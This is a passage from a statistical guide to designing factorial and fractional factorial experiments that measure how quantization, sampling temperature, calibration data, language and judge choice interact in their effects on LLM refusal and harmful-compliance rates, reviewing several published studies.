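Interactions are harder to estimate precisely than main effects. Under the equal-variance assumption, the difference of differences has a variance of 16σ²/*N*, four times that of a main effect. Halving the interaction, as textbooks do, gives it the same standard error as a main effect but also halves the effect to be detected. Kahan and colleagues warn that a trial sized for its main effects will usually be too small to detect interactions. Medical researchers often accept this because they mostly use factorial designs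 to reduce the number of participants. Walter and Belo cite a review of 44 trials, 82% of which had that purpose. A safety team looking for dangerous combinations needs a sample large enough to detect interactions.

### When one change at a time is enough

Testing one change at a time suits debugging better than running every combination. If a build starts producing gibberish, an engineer can undo the latest changes one by one until the gibberish stops. The effect is large enough to see in a few responses, and the engineer wants to find one fault rather than estimate an average. The engineer also uses each result to choose the next test, so committing in advance to all eight combinations of three changes would waste time.

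The method is also safe for predicting untested combinations when there is good reason to think that the factors barely interact, as there was with Banterhearts' queued requests. Small interactions don't make the method efficient, though, and they also let a team get most of a factorial's benefit by running only a fraction of its cells.

Changing one factor at a time can also be less expensive. The calculation above assumes that responses are the main expense. If each cell needs its own fine-tuned model, three two-level factors require eight models in a factorial experiment and four in a one-at-a-time experiment. The full factorial in the 2×2×2 example needs only four models because one of its factors is language, and the same model can answer in both languages.

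### Whether two changes interact depends on the scale

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests. One change alone raises the rate to 4%, another alone to 20%, and both together to 34%. Do the two changes interact?

One change alone raises the rate by 2 percentage points and the other by 18. From a baseline of 2%, the rate with both changes would be 22% if they didn't interact. The actual rate is 34%, which is 12 points higher.

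The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of compliance are 0.0204 at 2%, 0.0417 at 4% and 0.25 at 20%. The change that raises the rate from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04. Multiplying the odds of the model at 20% by the same factor gives 0.51, a probability of 33.8%, so there is practically no interaction on this scale. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because this turns multiplication into addition.

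Comparing the rates as ratios leads to yet another answer. One change doubles the rate and the other multiplies it by ten, so if their effects multiplied, both together would raise it twentyfold, from 2% to 40%. The actual rate is lower, at 34%.

Walter and Belo give the formulas. Writing *p*₀₀ for the rate with neither change, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ for the rates with one change each and *p*₁₁ for the rate with both, the measures are:

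| Scale | Interaction | No interaction | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀ | 0 | +12 points |
| Risk ratio | (*p*₁₁ × *p*₀₀) / (*p*₁₀ × *p*₀₁) | 1 | 0.85 |
| Odds ratio | OR₁₁ / (OR₁₀ × OR₀₁) | 1 | 1.01 |

Here OR₁₁ is the odds with both changes divided by the odds with neither, and OR₁₀ and OR₀₁ are the same ratio for each change alone. If two changes both have an effect and don't interact on one of these scales, they generally do interact on another. A claim that two changes don't interact is therefore incomplete without the scale.

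Risk ratios can also lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether a paper counts harmful responses or safe ones, and safety papers differ in which they count. In this example the safe rates are 98%, 96%, 80% and 66%. Multiplying their ratios predicts a joint safe rate of 78%, so the actual rate of 66% looks worse than expected. When harmful responses were counted, the same data looked better than expected (34% against 40%). Percentage-point differences and odds ratios don't have this problem, because swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the difference or inverts the odds ratio.

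The three-factor interaction in the 2×2×2 example was 4 points, but it almost disappears in odds, where it is a ratio of 0.97. The interaction between bit-width and text remains, with ratios of 1.66 in English and 1.61 in Swahili. An interaction is most robust to a change of scale when an effect changes direction, for example if a calibration text makes the 8-bit build safer and the 4-bit build less safe. *Annual Research Review*, on developmental disorders, identifies such reversals as the exception to the rule that an interaction's direction can depend on the scale.

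### Floors and ceilings

A rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and both limits distort interactions measured in percentage points. If a set of jailbreaks already succeeds 90% of the time, and one change alone raises that to 95% and another alone raises it to 97%, adding both increases to the baseline gives 102%. The interaction therefore has to be negative, whatever the changes do inside the model.

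Log-odds don't have that limit, but they are hard to estimate when rates are near 0% or 100%. If a build complies with 0 of 200 harmful requests, its observed log-odds are minus infinity. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%, a range with no lower bound in log-odds. A team can't measure an interaction precisely from such a cell on either a ratio or a log-odds scale.

Floors can also hide effects. If every build refuses every request, all seven estimated effects in a 2×2×2 experiment are zero, but the requests may just have been too easy to refuse. A pilot should therefore look for prompts that some builds refuse and others don't. Using such prompts improves the comparison between builds, but the resulting refusal rates no longer describe ordinary use.

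### Choosing the scale

Percentage points suit questions about how much harm a release will do. If a model receives a million harmful requests, a rise from 2% to 4% means 20,000 more harmful answers and a rise from 20% to 34% means 140,000, although the odds roughly double both times. Epidemiologists who advise on public health usually prefer this scale for the same reason. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* gives the example of smoking and asbestos, which together cause more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects, so removing either one also prevents some of the harm of the other. Similarly, in the model at 34%, the change that added 2 points on its own accounts for 14 points when the other change is present, so it may be well worth undoing.

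Questions about mechanism often need a different scale. *Annual Research Review* argues for multiplying effects when causes act in sequence, with one creating a vulnerable group and another acting on it. A harmful answer can arise in a similar way, because the model must fail to refuse and then be able to produce the content. If one change affects only the chance of refusal and the other affects only the model's ability, their effects on the rate of harmful answers should multiply. If they don't, that would be evidence against this account.

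Log-odds are a sensible default scale for comparing models with very different starting rates. Logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, also uses log-odds, as do its mixed-effects versions, so a team that runs one has chosen this scale, perhaps unintentionally. It is best to choose the main scale before seeing the results and to publish the rate in every cell so that readers can check the effects on other scales.

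### A nearly complete factorial of precision and temperature

The study by Prasad and Pal is the most direct published test of whether two deployment choices make each other's effects worse. It crosses quantization with sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often.

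Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families at three levels of precision (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They ran 161 of the 162 possible combinations and collected about 322,000 responses, or roughly 2,000 per combination. A panel of six language models judged the responses.

The clear damage from 4-bit quantization was concentrated in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%, multiplying the odds of a successful attack by about 2.5. The same multiplication would raise a 1% rate to only 2.4%, so equal damage could look small in a safer model. But a low starting rate could not explain why attack success stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models, so the difference between SmolLM3-3B and those seven is probably real.

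Prasad and Pal calculated a Compound Degradation Index to test whether quantization and temperature compound. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and they describe the results as largely sub-additive, meaning the joint damage was mostly no greater than the sum of the separate damages. When both changes raise a rate and all the rates stay below 50%, a result that is sub-additive in percentage points is also sub-additive in log-odds, so such a finding can be fairly robust to the choice of scale.

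*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) supports the same conclusion for a different kind of quantization, which compresses the model's working memory of the conversation but not its weights. The experiment repeated the test on four models at low bit-widths, using temperature 0.6 and three random seeds per model. In all 12 runs, the rate at which compression flipped the models' decisions stayed within 5 points of the rate at temperature 0.

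Temperature affected consistency more than average attack success. In vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of decision instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average changed only modestly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share of prompts with inconsistent decisions rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0. Across that paper's four models, compliance was lowest at 1.0, perhaps because the responses were less coherent.

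Two models with the same average compliance rate can differ in how well they withstand repeated attempts. Suppose each complies 20% of the time, one by always complying with the same fifth of the requests and the other by complying with any request one time in five. An attacker who tries each request ten times gets 20% of them past the first model and 89% past the second. Factors that don't interact in their effect on the average rate might still interact in their effect on how consistently the model responds to the same request, so a team needs to estimate effects on the two separately.

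Prasad and Pal's design also has a problem that the missing cell has nothing to do with. They made the 8-bit builds with GPTQ and the 4-bit builds with AWQ:

| | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | tested | not tested |
| 4-bit | not tested | tested |

Bit-width and quantizer are therefore confounded, and testing more temperatures, models or responses would not separate them. Comparisons with the 16-bit model are still valid tests of each combination of bit-width and quantizer. For example, 4-bit AWQ weakened SmolLM3-3B, but this result doesn't show that another 4-bit quantizer would have done so.

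The quantizer can matter even when the number of bits is the same. Kaya compared AWQ with plain rounding in builds that both stored 4.5 bits per weight. Both methods made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply that the test had started. Plain rounding also reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 10.3 points, but AWQ did not reproduce that drop.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) avoided the confounding by using GPTQ at both 8 and 4 bits, but it measured medical accuracy and the quality of health advice, not refusal.

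Adding GPTQ at 4 bits to Prasad and Pal's experiment would take 54 more cells, or about 108,000 responses. Testing the new builds only at temperature 0 would take nine cells, or about 18,000 responses. Either option would let us compare bit-widths under GPTQ and quantizers at 4 bits. Estimating the interaction between bit-width and quantizer would also require AWQ at 8 bits.

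## Which interactions studies have found

A team that runs only some of the cells in a factorial experiment has to assume that certain interactions are small. Published studies can help the team choose which ones, but many measured only accuracy or text quality, and those results may not hold for refusals.

### Model and quantizer

Kadadekar's audit measured text quality and refusals for six models from four families. It crossed the models with nine formats (seven levels of precision in llama.cpp's GGUF format, plus 4-bit AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ) and tested 51 of the 54 combinations. In the 4-bit GGUF builds (Q4_K_M), the refusal rate stayed within 3 points of the baseline for all six models. With AWQ and GPTQ, how much the refusal rate fell depended heavily on the model. The table shows the change in points for the seven AWQ and GPTQ builds whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while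 their text quality held up.

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | no build | −55.5 |

Llama 3.2 1B lost 56 points more than Mistral 7B when quantized with GPTQ, which is a very large interaction. AWQ and GPTQ round weights in quite different ways, but within each model the losses they cause are less than 7 points apart. This suggests that the losses share a cause.

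That cause could be the engine, since the GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in other software. A change of engine could also explain the 25-point drop in Banterhearts, where the copy in the new engine had full-precision weights. Both Llama 3.2 1B builds in the table also scored about 8 points above the baseline on BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text. Rounding rarely improves a model that much, but a change in how the software formats prompts might both improve the text and weaken refusals. Running the 16-bit model in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would test this guess.

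### Why pooling models misleads

Kadadekar also tested whether quality predicts safety by calculating, for each model, the correlation between quality and safety measures across levels of precision. Each of the 36 pairs of measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. The correlation between BERTScore and refusal, for example, was positive in three models and negative in the other three.

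This result does not support using quality as a stand-in for safety, but it is weaker evidence that models differ than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would agree on the sign only one time in 32. They would therefore disagree on about 35 of the 36 pairings by chance alone. The refusal losses in the table are much better evidence that models differ.

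Kadadekar describes the split as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when someone pools the groups. Suppose a team collects these invented harmful-compliance rates:

| | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% of 900 | 40% of 100 |
| Large model | 2% of 100 | 6% of 900 |
| Both models | 27.2% of 1,000 | 9.4% of 1,000 |

Quantizing each model to 4 bits makes it comply with harmful requests more often. The 4-bit builds still look far safer in the pooled figures, because most of their responses came from the large model, which was safer to begin with. Real collections of test results could easily have this imbalance, since people have more reason to compress a large model.

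A factorial with equal numbers in every cell avoids the reversal. Its averages would be 16% at 8 bits and 23% at 4 bits. But a balanced main effect is still an average over models, and the effect may differ between them, which is closer to what Kadadekar's correlations show. A team should therefore also report the effect for each model.

### Accuracy as a guide to refusal

The largest study of how bit-width, quantizer and model size combine measured only quality. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 76 quantized configurations on 11 benchmarks. They reported retention, the share of the original model's above-chance score that the quantized model keeps. The table gives retention for three sizes of Qwen3, all quantized with GPTQ.

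| | 0.6B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 100.7% | 100.1% | 100.1% |
| 4-bit | 70.8% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 3-bit | 30.6% | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| 2-bit | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

Model size matters a great deal at 3 and 4 bits but hardly at all at 2 or 8. An experiment comparing the smallest and largest models would estimate the interaction between size and bit width at about 3 points if it used 8-bit and 2-bit builds, but 58 points if it used 8-bit and 3-bit builds. A two-level design can therefore miss a large interaction if, at each level, either every model works or every model fails.

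The choice of quantizer also matters more at 3 bits than at 4. For Qwen3-8B, GPTQ beat plain rounding by 5 points of retention at 4 bits and by 45 at 3 bits. Which quantizer was better could depend on the model. At 3 bits, GPTQ beat AWQ by 9 points on Llama-2-7B but lost to it by 6 on Llama-3-8B.

There is evidence that refusal doesn't follow the same pattern. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* included a refusal test of 450 harmful medical requests alongside its accuracy tests. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen2.5-7B lost little accuracy on two medical exams (59.6% to 58.9% and 29.7% to 29.2%), but its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%.

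The paper reports this as a 17.8% loss relative to the starting rate. The drop is 6.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points if the two sets of responses are treated as independent. The paper's largest relative loss, 28.3% for Meditron-7B, is a fall from 10.2% to 7.3%, well within the noise. The study therefore gives only modest evidence that 4-bit rounding weakened refusals, but it does show that a steady exam score guarantees little about refusals. Refusal rates differed much more between models, ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% at full precision.

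### Calibration data and bit-width

*When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* tested whether calibration data matters more with fewer bits. It compared general text with a mixture that included exam-style questions, using six models, ten accuracy tasks and four random seeds. The table shows how many points the mixture added to average accuracy.

| Quantizer | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
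|---|---|---|---|
| SignRound V2 | +1.83 | +0.36 | +0.01 |
| OmniQuant | +1.78 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| GPTQ | −0.44 | +0.23 | −0.07 |
| AWQ | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

For SignRound V2 and OmniQuant, which adjust their rounding over many passes, the choice of calibration text mattered only at 2 bits. (OmniQuant's 2-bit figure leaves out one model that had collapsed.) GPTQ and AWQ show no such pattern, but nearly all their 2-bit models had collapsed, so better text could do little to improve them. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where 2-bit GPTQ still worked to some extent, the mixture added 2.33 points. The interaction between calibration data and bit-width seems to depend on the quantizer and on whether the model still functions.

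Most of SignRound V2's gain was on tasks like those in the mixture. In five of the models, accuracy rose by 3.86 points on three tasks that the mixture targeted and by 0.20 points on five that it didn't. The study didn't test whether safety works the same way, but if it does, calibrating on exam questions would do little to protect refusals, and a team would have to put harmful requests and refusals in the calibration data.

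The closest evidence on safety comes from Chen and colleagues' tests, where bit-width had an effect of at most 7 points with any of their calibration sets. This leaves little room for an interaction, at least with quantizers that also fine-tune.

The effect of calibration data can also differ between models. When *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* calibrated with medical exam questions instead of encyclopedia text, 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B's score on that same exam fell from 53.1% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen2.5-7B's stayed near 59%. Llama's drop is surprising, and some of the paper's scores may reflect trouble with the answer format, because the unquantized Llama got only 17.8% on another four-option exam, which is worse than guessing.

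### Calibration language and test language

Calibration text is usually English, even for models used in many languages. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits, calibrating with text in English, French, Swahili, Chinese or isiXhosa, or with one of three multilingual mixes. They measured the resulting models' perplexity in ten languages.

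With AWQ on Llama, each language generally did best when the calibration text was in that language, which is an interaction between calibration language and test language. IsiXhosa text also helped with the related languages Zulu and Sotho. The multilingual mixes were best on average, lowering perplexity by up to 3.52 points compared with English text. On Llama, however, French text with AWQ and Swahili text with GPTQ did slightly worse than English text.

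The gains were less clear on practical tasks. With GPTQ, Swahili text raised average accuracy on a logical inference test from 45.5% to 46.2%, which is within the noise, but lowered it on a general knowledge test from 48.9% to 44.3%. These figures average over languages, so they can't show whether matching the languages helped.

Chimoto and colleagues conclude that GPTQ is more sensitive than AWQ to the language of the calibration text. But they used about four times as much text for GPTQ, and its English baseline came from a different source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantizer. The study also didn't measure safety. Better Swahili calibration might make a model safer by helping it recognise harmful requests in Swahili, or less safe by helping it answer them competently.

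### Precision and language

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) measured safety in English, Korean and Arabic. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests with translations, and collected three responses to each request. The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe responses changed in the 4-bit builds.

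| Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 7B, AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |

In all 12 comparisons, the change from the unquantized model was worse in Korean or Arabic than in English, by 1.7 to 12 points. This also holds in log-odds, which matters because the starting rates were very different. The unquantized Llama gave safe responses to 83% of requests in English and only 15% in Korean. A team that tested these builds only in English would have found little or no damage in Gemma and Qwen.

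The largest loss, Llama's 16.5 points in Arabic, may not reflect a loss of safety specifically. The same build's score on an English multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, so it had a more general problem. The judge also had a separate label for nonsensical replies, so a response that was no longer safe was not necessarily harmful. Qwen's GPTQ build is more convincing evidence because it lost 7 to 9 points outside English while keeping most of its multiple-choice score.

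Bit-width and quantizer are confounded here as well, because the 8-bit builds used three other methods, all of which also round the activations. Apart from one Gemma build that collapsed, the 8-bit builds lost at most 5.4 points in any language. These 4-bit recipes did more damage outside English, but the results don't show whether the number of bits was the cause.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) suggests why other languages might be more fragile. It found that models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally in low-resource languages (those with little training text), but the signal is weaker. Rounding errors of the same size could therefore change more decisions about whether to refuse. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Korean and Arabic have far more training text than the languages where refusal is weakest.

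The interaction can also increase safety. Al Hakim and colleagues proposed a repair that keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest with AWQ. Compared with the unquantized Llama, it raised the share of safe responses by 7 percentage points in English, 51 in Korean and 57 in Arabic. Preserving the original weights can't by itself explain results so far above the original model's.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

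If a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, the model may be generally unsafe, Swahili may weaken its refusals, or that request may be unusually hard to refuse in Swahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. They tested 61 configurations (16 models with up to four sampling settings each) on all ten languages of MultiJail, collecting ten responses per prompt and 1.9 million in total.

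They analysed the responses with item response theory, which researchers developed for exams, to separate how able a student is from how hard a question is. Here the student is a model configuration, the question is a prompt, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

*P*(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The other terms are:

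- *θ*: the model's general safety.
- *δ*: how much safer this model is in this language than in English, beyond what the other terms predict. This is the interaction between model and language.
- *β*: how hard the prompt is to refuse in English.
- *γ*: how much harder the language makes every prompt.
- *τ*: how much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond *β* and *γ*. This is the interaction between prompt and language.
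- *α*: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. In an invented case where *α* is 1, *θ* is 2 and *β* is 0, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili makes every prompt harder by 0.5, the chance falls to 82%. If the model is also weak in Swahili, with a *δ* of −0.7, it falls to 69%. If the prompt also has a *τ* of 1.8, it falls to 27%. A raw success rate would combine these effects.

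The responses alone don't determine *γ* and *τ*, because adding 1 to a language's *γ* and subtracting 1 from every *τ* in that language would give exactly the same predictions. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages and assumed that their *τ* values were close to zero. They also assumed that most other *τ* values were small.

In simulations, the method worked well when equal numbers of prompts became harder and easier in translation. It failed when half of all prompts became harder, because 60% of the anchors it chose had themselves changed in difficulty, slightly worse than choosing at random. If most translation errors in a test shift difficulty in the same direction, what looks like an effect of the language may be due to those errors.

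### How bad translations create language effects

Some of MultiJail's translations change the request. In the Bengali version, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car, and "drugs" became "medicine". In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. A model that explains how to warm up a car may look unsafe in Bengali if the judge treats the request as harmful. A mistranslation can also make a model look safer in a language if it removes the harmful part of the request and the judge accepts the harmless answer.

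Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 11% had noticeable problems or worse. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, so it doesn't account for most differences between languages. It did matter for the outliers, since six of the 50 most extreme values involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

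Even a good translation can change how a request is understood. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of *τ* involved ideas that don't carry over well, such as American social security numbers. MultiJail also contains questions that are harmless in any language, such as how to *prevent* credit card fraud.

Translation errors are less of a problem for the interaction between bit-width and language. The 16-bit model and the 4-bit build receive the same Bengali text, so an error that affects both equally cancels when a team compares them in percentage points. An error can still hide damage if the mistranslated request no longer calls for a refusal, because the prompt then can't show whether the 4-bit build has become less likely to refuse. Native speakers should check that each translation preserves the harmful request, and the team should fix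 or drop faulty prompts in every language before running the experiment.

### Models that are weaker in English

The language in which a model is least safe varies between models. Earlier work led researchers to expect it to be a low-resource language, and some studies do find this. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports that models refused, on average, 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations they tested gave unsafe responses most often in English.

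The 22 configurations consisted of all 16 of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek's and 2 of the 5 from Anthropic's Claude. Grok's unsafe responses made up 22.0% of the total in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The count exaggerates how common the reversal is because it treats four sampling settings of one model as four independent models. With one configuration per model, the reversal appeared in 6 of 16.

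Pooling results across configurations can mislead. Over all 61 configurations, Grok's high rates of unsafe responses in English raised the overall English rate, which was the highest of any language, although most configurations were less safe in some other language.

The researchers don't know why the reversal happens, but they ruled out some explanations. Incomprehension doesn't explain why Grok seemed safer in Bengali. Only about 2% of its responses in the four languages they checked showed that it hadn't understood the question, and after they removed those, English was still at least 6 points worse than Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. Manual checks of 300 responses supported the judge's labels, typically finding detailed help in English and a short refusal in the other language. The reversal may happen because developers balanced helpfulness and safety differently when they trained these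 models, or because the prompts, which people wrote in English, work better in English.

The prompts probably do matter somewhat. On a second test, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were weakest in English, the same number as on the first test, which the paper treats as a replication. But eight Grok configurations dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations joined it, so whether a model shows the reversal depends partly on the test.

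*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that AfriqueQwen complied with harmful requests in English more often than the other models tested. All the models did worse in low-resource languages, but by different amounts, and their safety was more stable in Swahili than in Twi or Hausa. A team therefore can't predict each model's safety in each language by testing one model in several languages, testing several models in English, and adding the results.

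### Which interactions a design can leave out

The table rates each pair of factors by the evidence on safety. An interaction is "large" if ignoring it could hide or reverse a study's main finding, and "small" if ignoring it probably wouldn't. "Mixed" means the results conflict, and "untested" means none of these studies measured the interaction for safety.

| Factors | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
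| Model × quantizer | Large | GPTQ cost 12 points of refusal in one model and 68 in another, though the engine may be partly responsible (Kadadekar) |
| Language × model | Large | Grok was weakest in English, and GPT models often in Swahili or Javanese (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Bit-width × language | Large | 4-bit builds lost 2 to 12 points more outside English, with bit-width and quantizer confounded (Al Hakim and colleagues) |
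| Order of changes × quantizer | Large | Reversing the order of quantization and unlearning changed hazardous knowledge by 1 point with AWQ and 18 with GPTQ (Kolbeinsson and colleagues) |
| Bit-width × model size | Mixed | Llama 3.2 1B lost more refusal than the 3B model with GPTQ (Kadadekar), but less safety in Banterhearts' 4-bit tests |
| Bit-width × judge | Mixed | The largest GPTQ loss was 68 points on the main refusal measure and 51 by a language-model judge (Kadadekar) |
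| Bit-width × calibration data | Small from 8 to 4 bits | At most about 7 points, with quantizers that also fine-tune (Chen and colleagues) |
| Bit-width × quantizer | Small from 8 to 4 bits | The same tests by Chen and colleagues; at 3 bits, quantizers differ sharply in accuracy (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Precision × temperature | Small | Joint damage was mostly no greater than the sum of the separate effects (Prasad and Pal) |
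| Calibration language × test language | Untested | Matching the languages improved perplexity (Chimoto and colleagues) |
| Calibration data × model size | Untested | None |
| Language × model size | Untested | None |

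## Running only a fraction of the combinations

Each added two-level factor doubles the number of cells in a full factorial, so three factors make 8 cells and ten make 1,024. In a fractional factorial, the team runs a balanced subset of the cells and makes up for the missing ones by assuming that some interactions are close to zero. The British statistician David Finney introduced the method in 1945. In 1961, George Box and Stuart Hunter published the system that statisticians still use to grade these designs.

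### Half of a familiar experiment

The 2×2×2 example can show what is lost by running only a fraction of the combinations, because all eight of its invented rates are known. B now stands for bit-width, C for calibration text and L for language, with 4-bit, text B and Swahili coded as +1. Suppose the team runs only the four cells in which the three signs multiply to +1.

| Cell | B | C | L | Rate |
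|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, text A, English | + | − | − | 9% |
| 8-bit, text B, English | − | + | − | 7% |
| 8-bit, text A, Swahili | − | − | + | 8% |
| 4-bit, text B, Swahili | + | + | + | 34% |

The main effect of calibration text comes out at (7 + 34)/2 − (9 + 8)/2, or 12 points. The full experiment gave 7.

The extra 5 points come from the interaction between bit-width and language. In each of these four cells, the sign of C equals the sign of B times the sign of L, so the column for the main effect of text is identical to the column for that interaction. The estimate from that column is therefore the main effect plus half the interaction, or 7 + 10/2 = 12. Two effects that share a column are aliased. Bit-width is aliased with the interaction between text and language, which is only 2 points, so its estimate is 14 points instead of 13.

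The other four cells combine the same effects with opposite signs, so the estimate for text would be 7 − 5, or 2 points. That half also leaves out the 34% cell, the most dangerous of the eight.

### Sixteen cells for five factors

The running case has two more factors, model size (S, with the large model as +1) and judge (J, with judge 2 as +1). To halve the 32 cells, a team writes out all 16 combinations of B, C, L and S and then sets the judge by a rule called a generator, here J = BCLS. If the four signs multiply to +1, judge 2 scores the cell, and otherwise judge 1 does.

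Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, which statisticians write as I. Multiplying both sides of the generator by J therefore gives

I = BCLSJ

This is the defining relation, and it yields every alias in the design. Multiplying an effect by BCLSJ and crossing out any letter that appears twice gives the effect that shares its column. For bit-width, B × BCLSJ leaves CLSJ. The table lists all 15 pairs.

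| Effect | Alias | Effect | Alias | Effect | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | CLSJ | BC | LSJ | CL | BSJ |
| C | BLSJ | BL | CSJ | CS | BLJ |
| L | BCSJ | BS | CLJ | CJ | BLS |
| S | BCLJ | BJ | CLS | LS | BCJ |
| J | BCLS | LJ | BCS | SJ | BCL |

Each main effect is confounded with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction is confounded with a three-factor one. If interactions among three or more factors are negligible, the 16 cells are enough to estimate all five main effects and all ten two-factor interactions separately.

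Box and Hunter's grade, the resolution, is the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation:

- Resolution III: main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions, as in the four-cell example, where I = BCL.
- Resolution IV: main effects are free of two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions are aliased with each other.
- Resolution V: main effects and two-factor interactions are all free of one another. The half-fraction above has this grade.

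This half-fraction saves only the second judge's scoring, which is usually a small part of the work. Each combination of bit-width, calibration text, language and size goes to exactly one judge, so the team still has to make all eight builds and collect all 16 sets of responses. A team that wants fewer responses could leave the judge out of the defining relation, run 8 of the 16 combinations of the other four factors using I = BCLS, and have both judges score everything. That design has resolution IV, so the interaction between bit-width and language, for example, could not be separated from the one between calibration text and size.

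### A false effect of bit-width in eight cells

Two generators cut the design to a quarter. With S = BC and J = BL, the team writes out the eight combinations of bit-width, text and language, and the rules fix the other two factors. The generators give BCS and BLJ, and multiplying these together gives a third term:

I = BCS = BLJ = CLSJ

The shortest term has three letters, so this is a resolution III design. Every effect now has three aliases. Leaving out interactions of three or more factors, the seven columns are:

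- B = CS = LJ
- C = BS
- L = BJ
- S = BC
- J = BL
- CL = SJ
- CJ = LS

A textbook appendix, *Tables of 2^{k-p} Fractional Factorial Designs*, lists this design as having no "clear" effects, because every main effect and two-factor interaction shares its column with at least one other. The estimate for bit-width is its main effect plus half the interaction between text and size and half the interaction between language and judge.

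Suppose that bit-width does nothing. Every build complies with 10% of harmful requests, in English and in Swahili. Judge 1 labels every response correctly. Judge 2 is also right in English, but in Swahili it mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones often enough to record 30%. The team would see these invented rates:

| Bit-width | Text | Language | Size | Judge | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
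| 8-bit | A | English | large | 2 | 10% |
| 4-bit | A | English | small | 1 | 10% |
| 8-bit | B | English | small | 2 | 10% |
| 4-bit | B | English | large | 1 | 10% |
| 8-bit | A | Swahili | large | 1 | 10% |
| 4-bit | A | Swahili | small | 2 | 30% |
| 8-bit | B | Swahili | small | 1 | 10% |
| 4-bit | B | Swahili | large | 2 | 30% |

The 4-bit builds average 20% and the 8-bit builds 10%, so the team finds a 10-point effect of bit-width that doesn't exist. It appears because judge 2 scored Swahili only when the build was 4-bit. The eight rates also give effects of 10 points for language, 10 for judge and zero for everything else, and the team can't tell from them alone that the bit-width effect is false. With the 16-cell half-fraction, the team would have estimated a bit-width effect of zero and a 20-point interaction between language and judge.

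Collecting more data in the same cells wouldn't separate the effect of bit-width from the interaction between language and judge. Ten times as many prompts, or ten fresh builds per cell, would reduce the uncertainty around the 10 points, but the two effects would still be aliased because every repeat of a cell has the same signs as the original. To separate them, the team needs cells in which their signs differ.

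### Adding cells to break an alias

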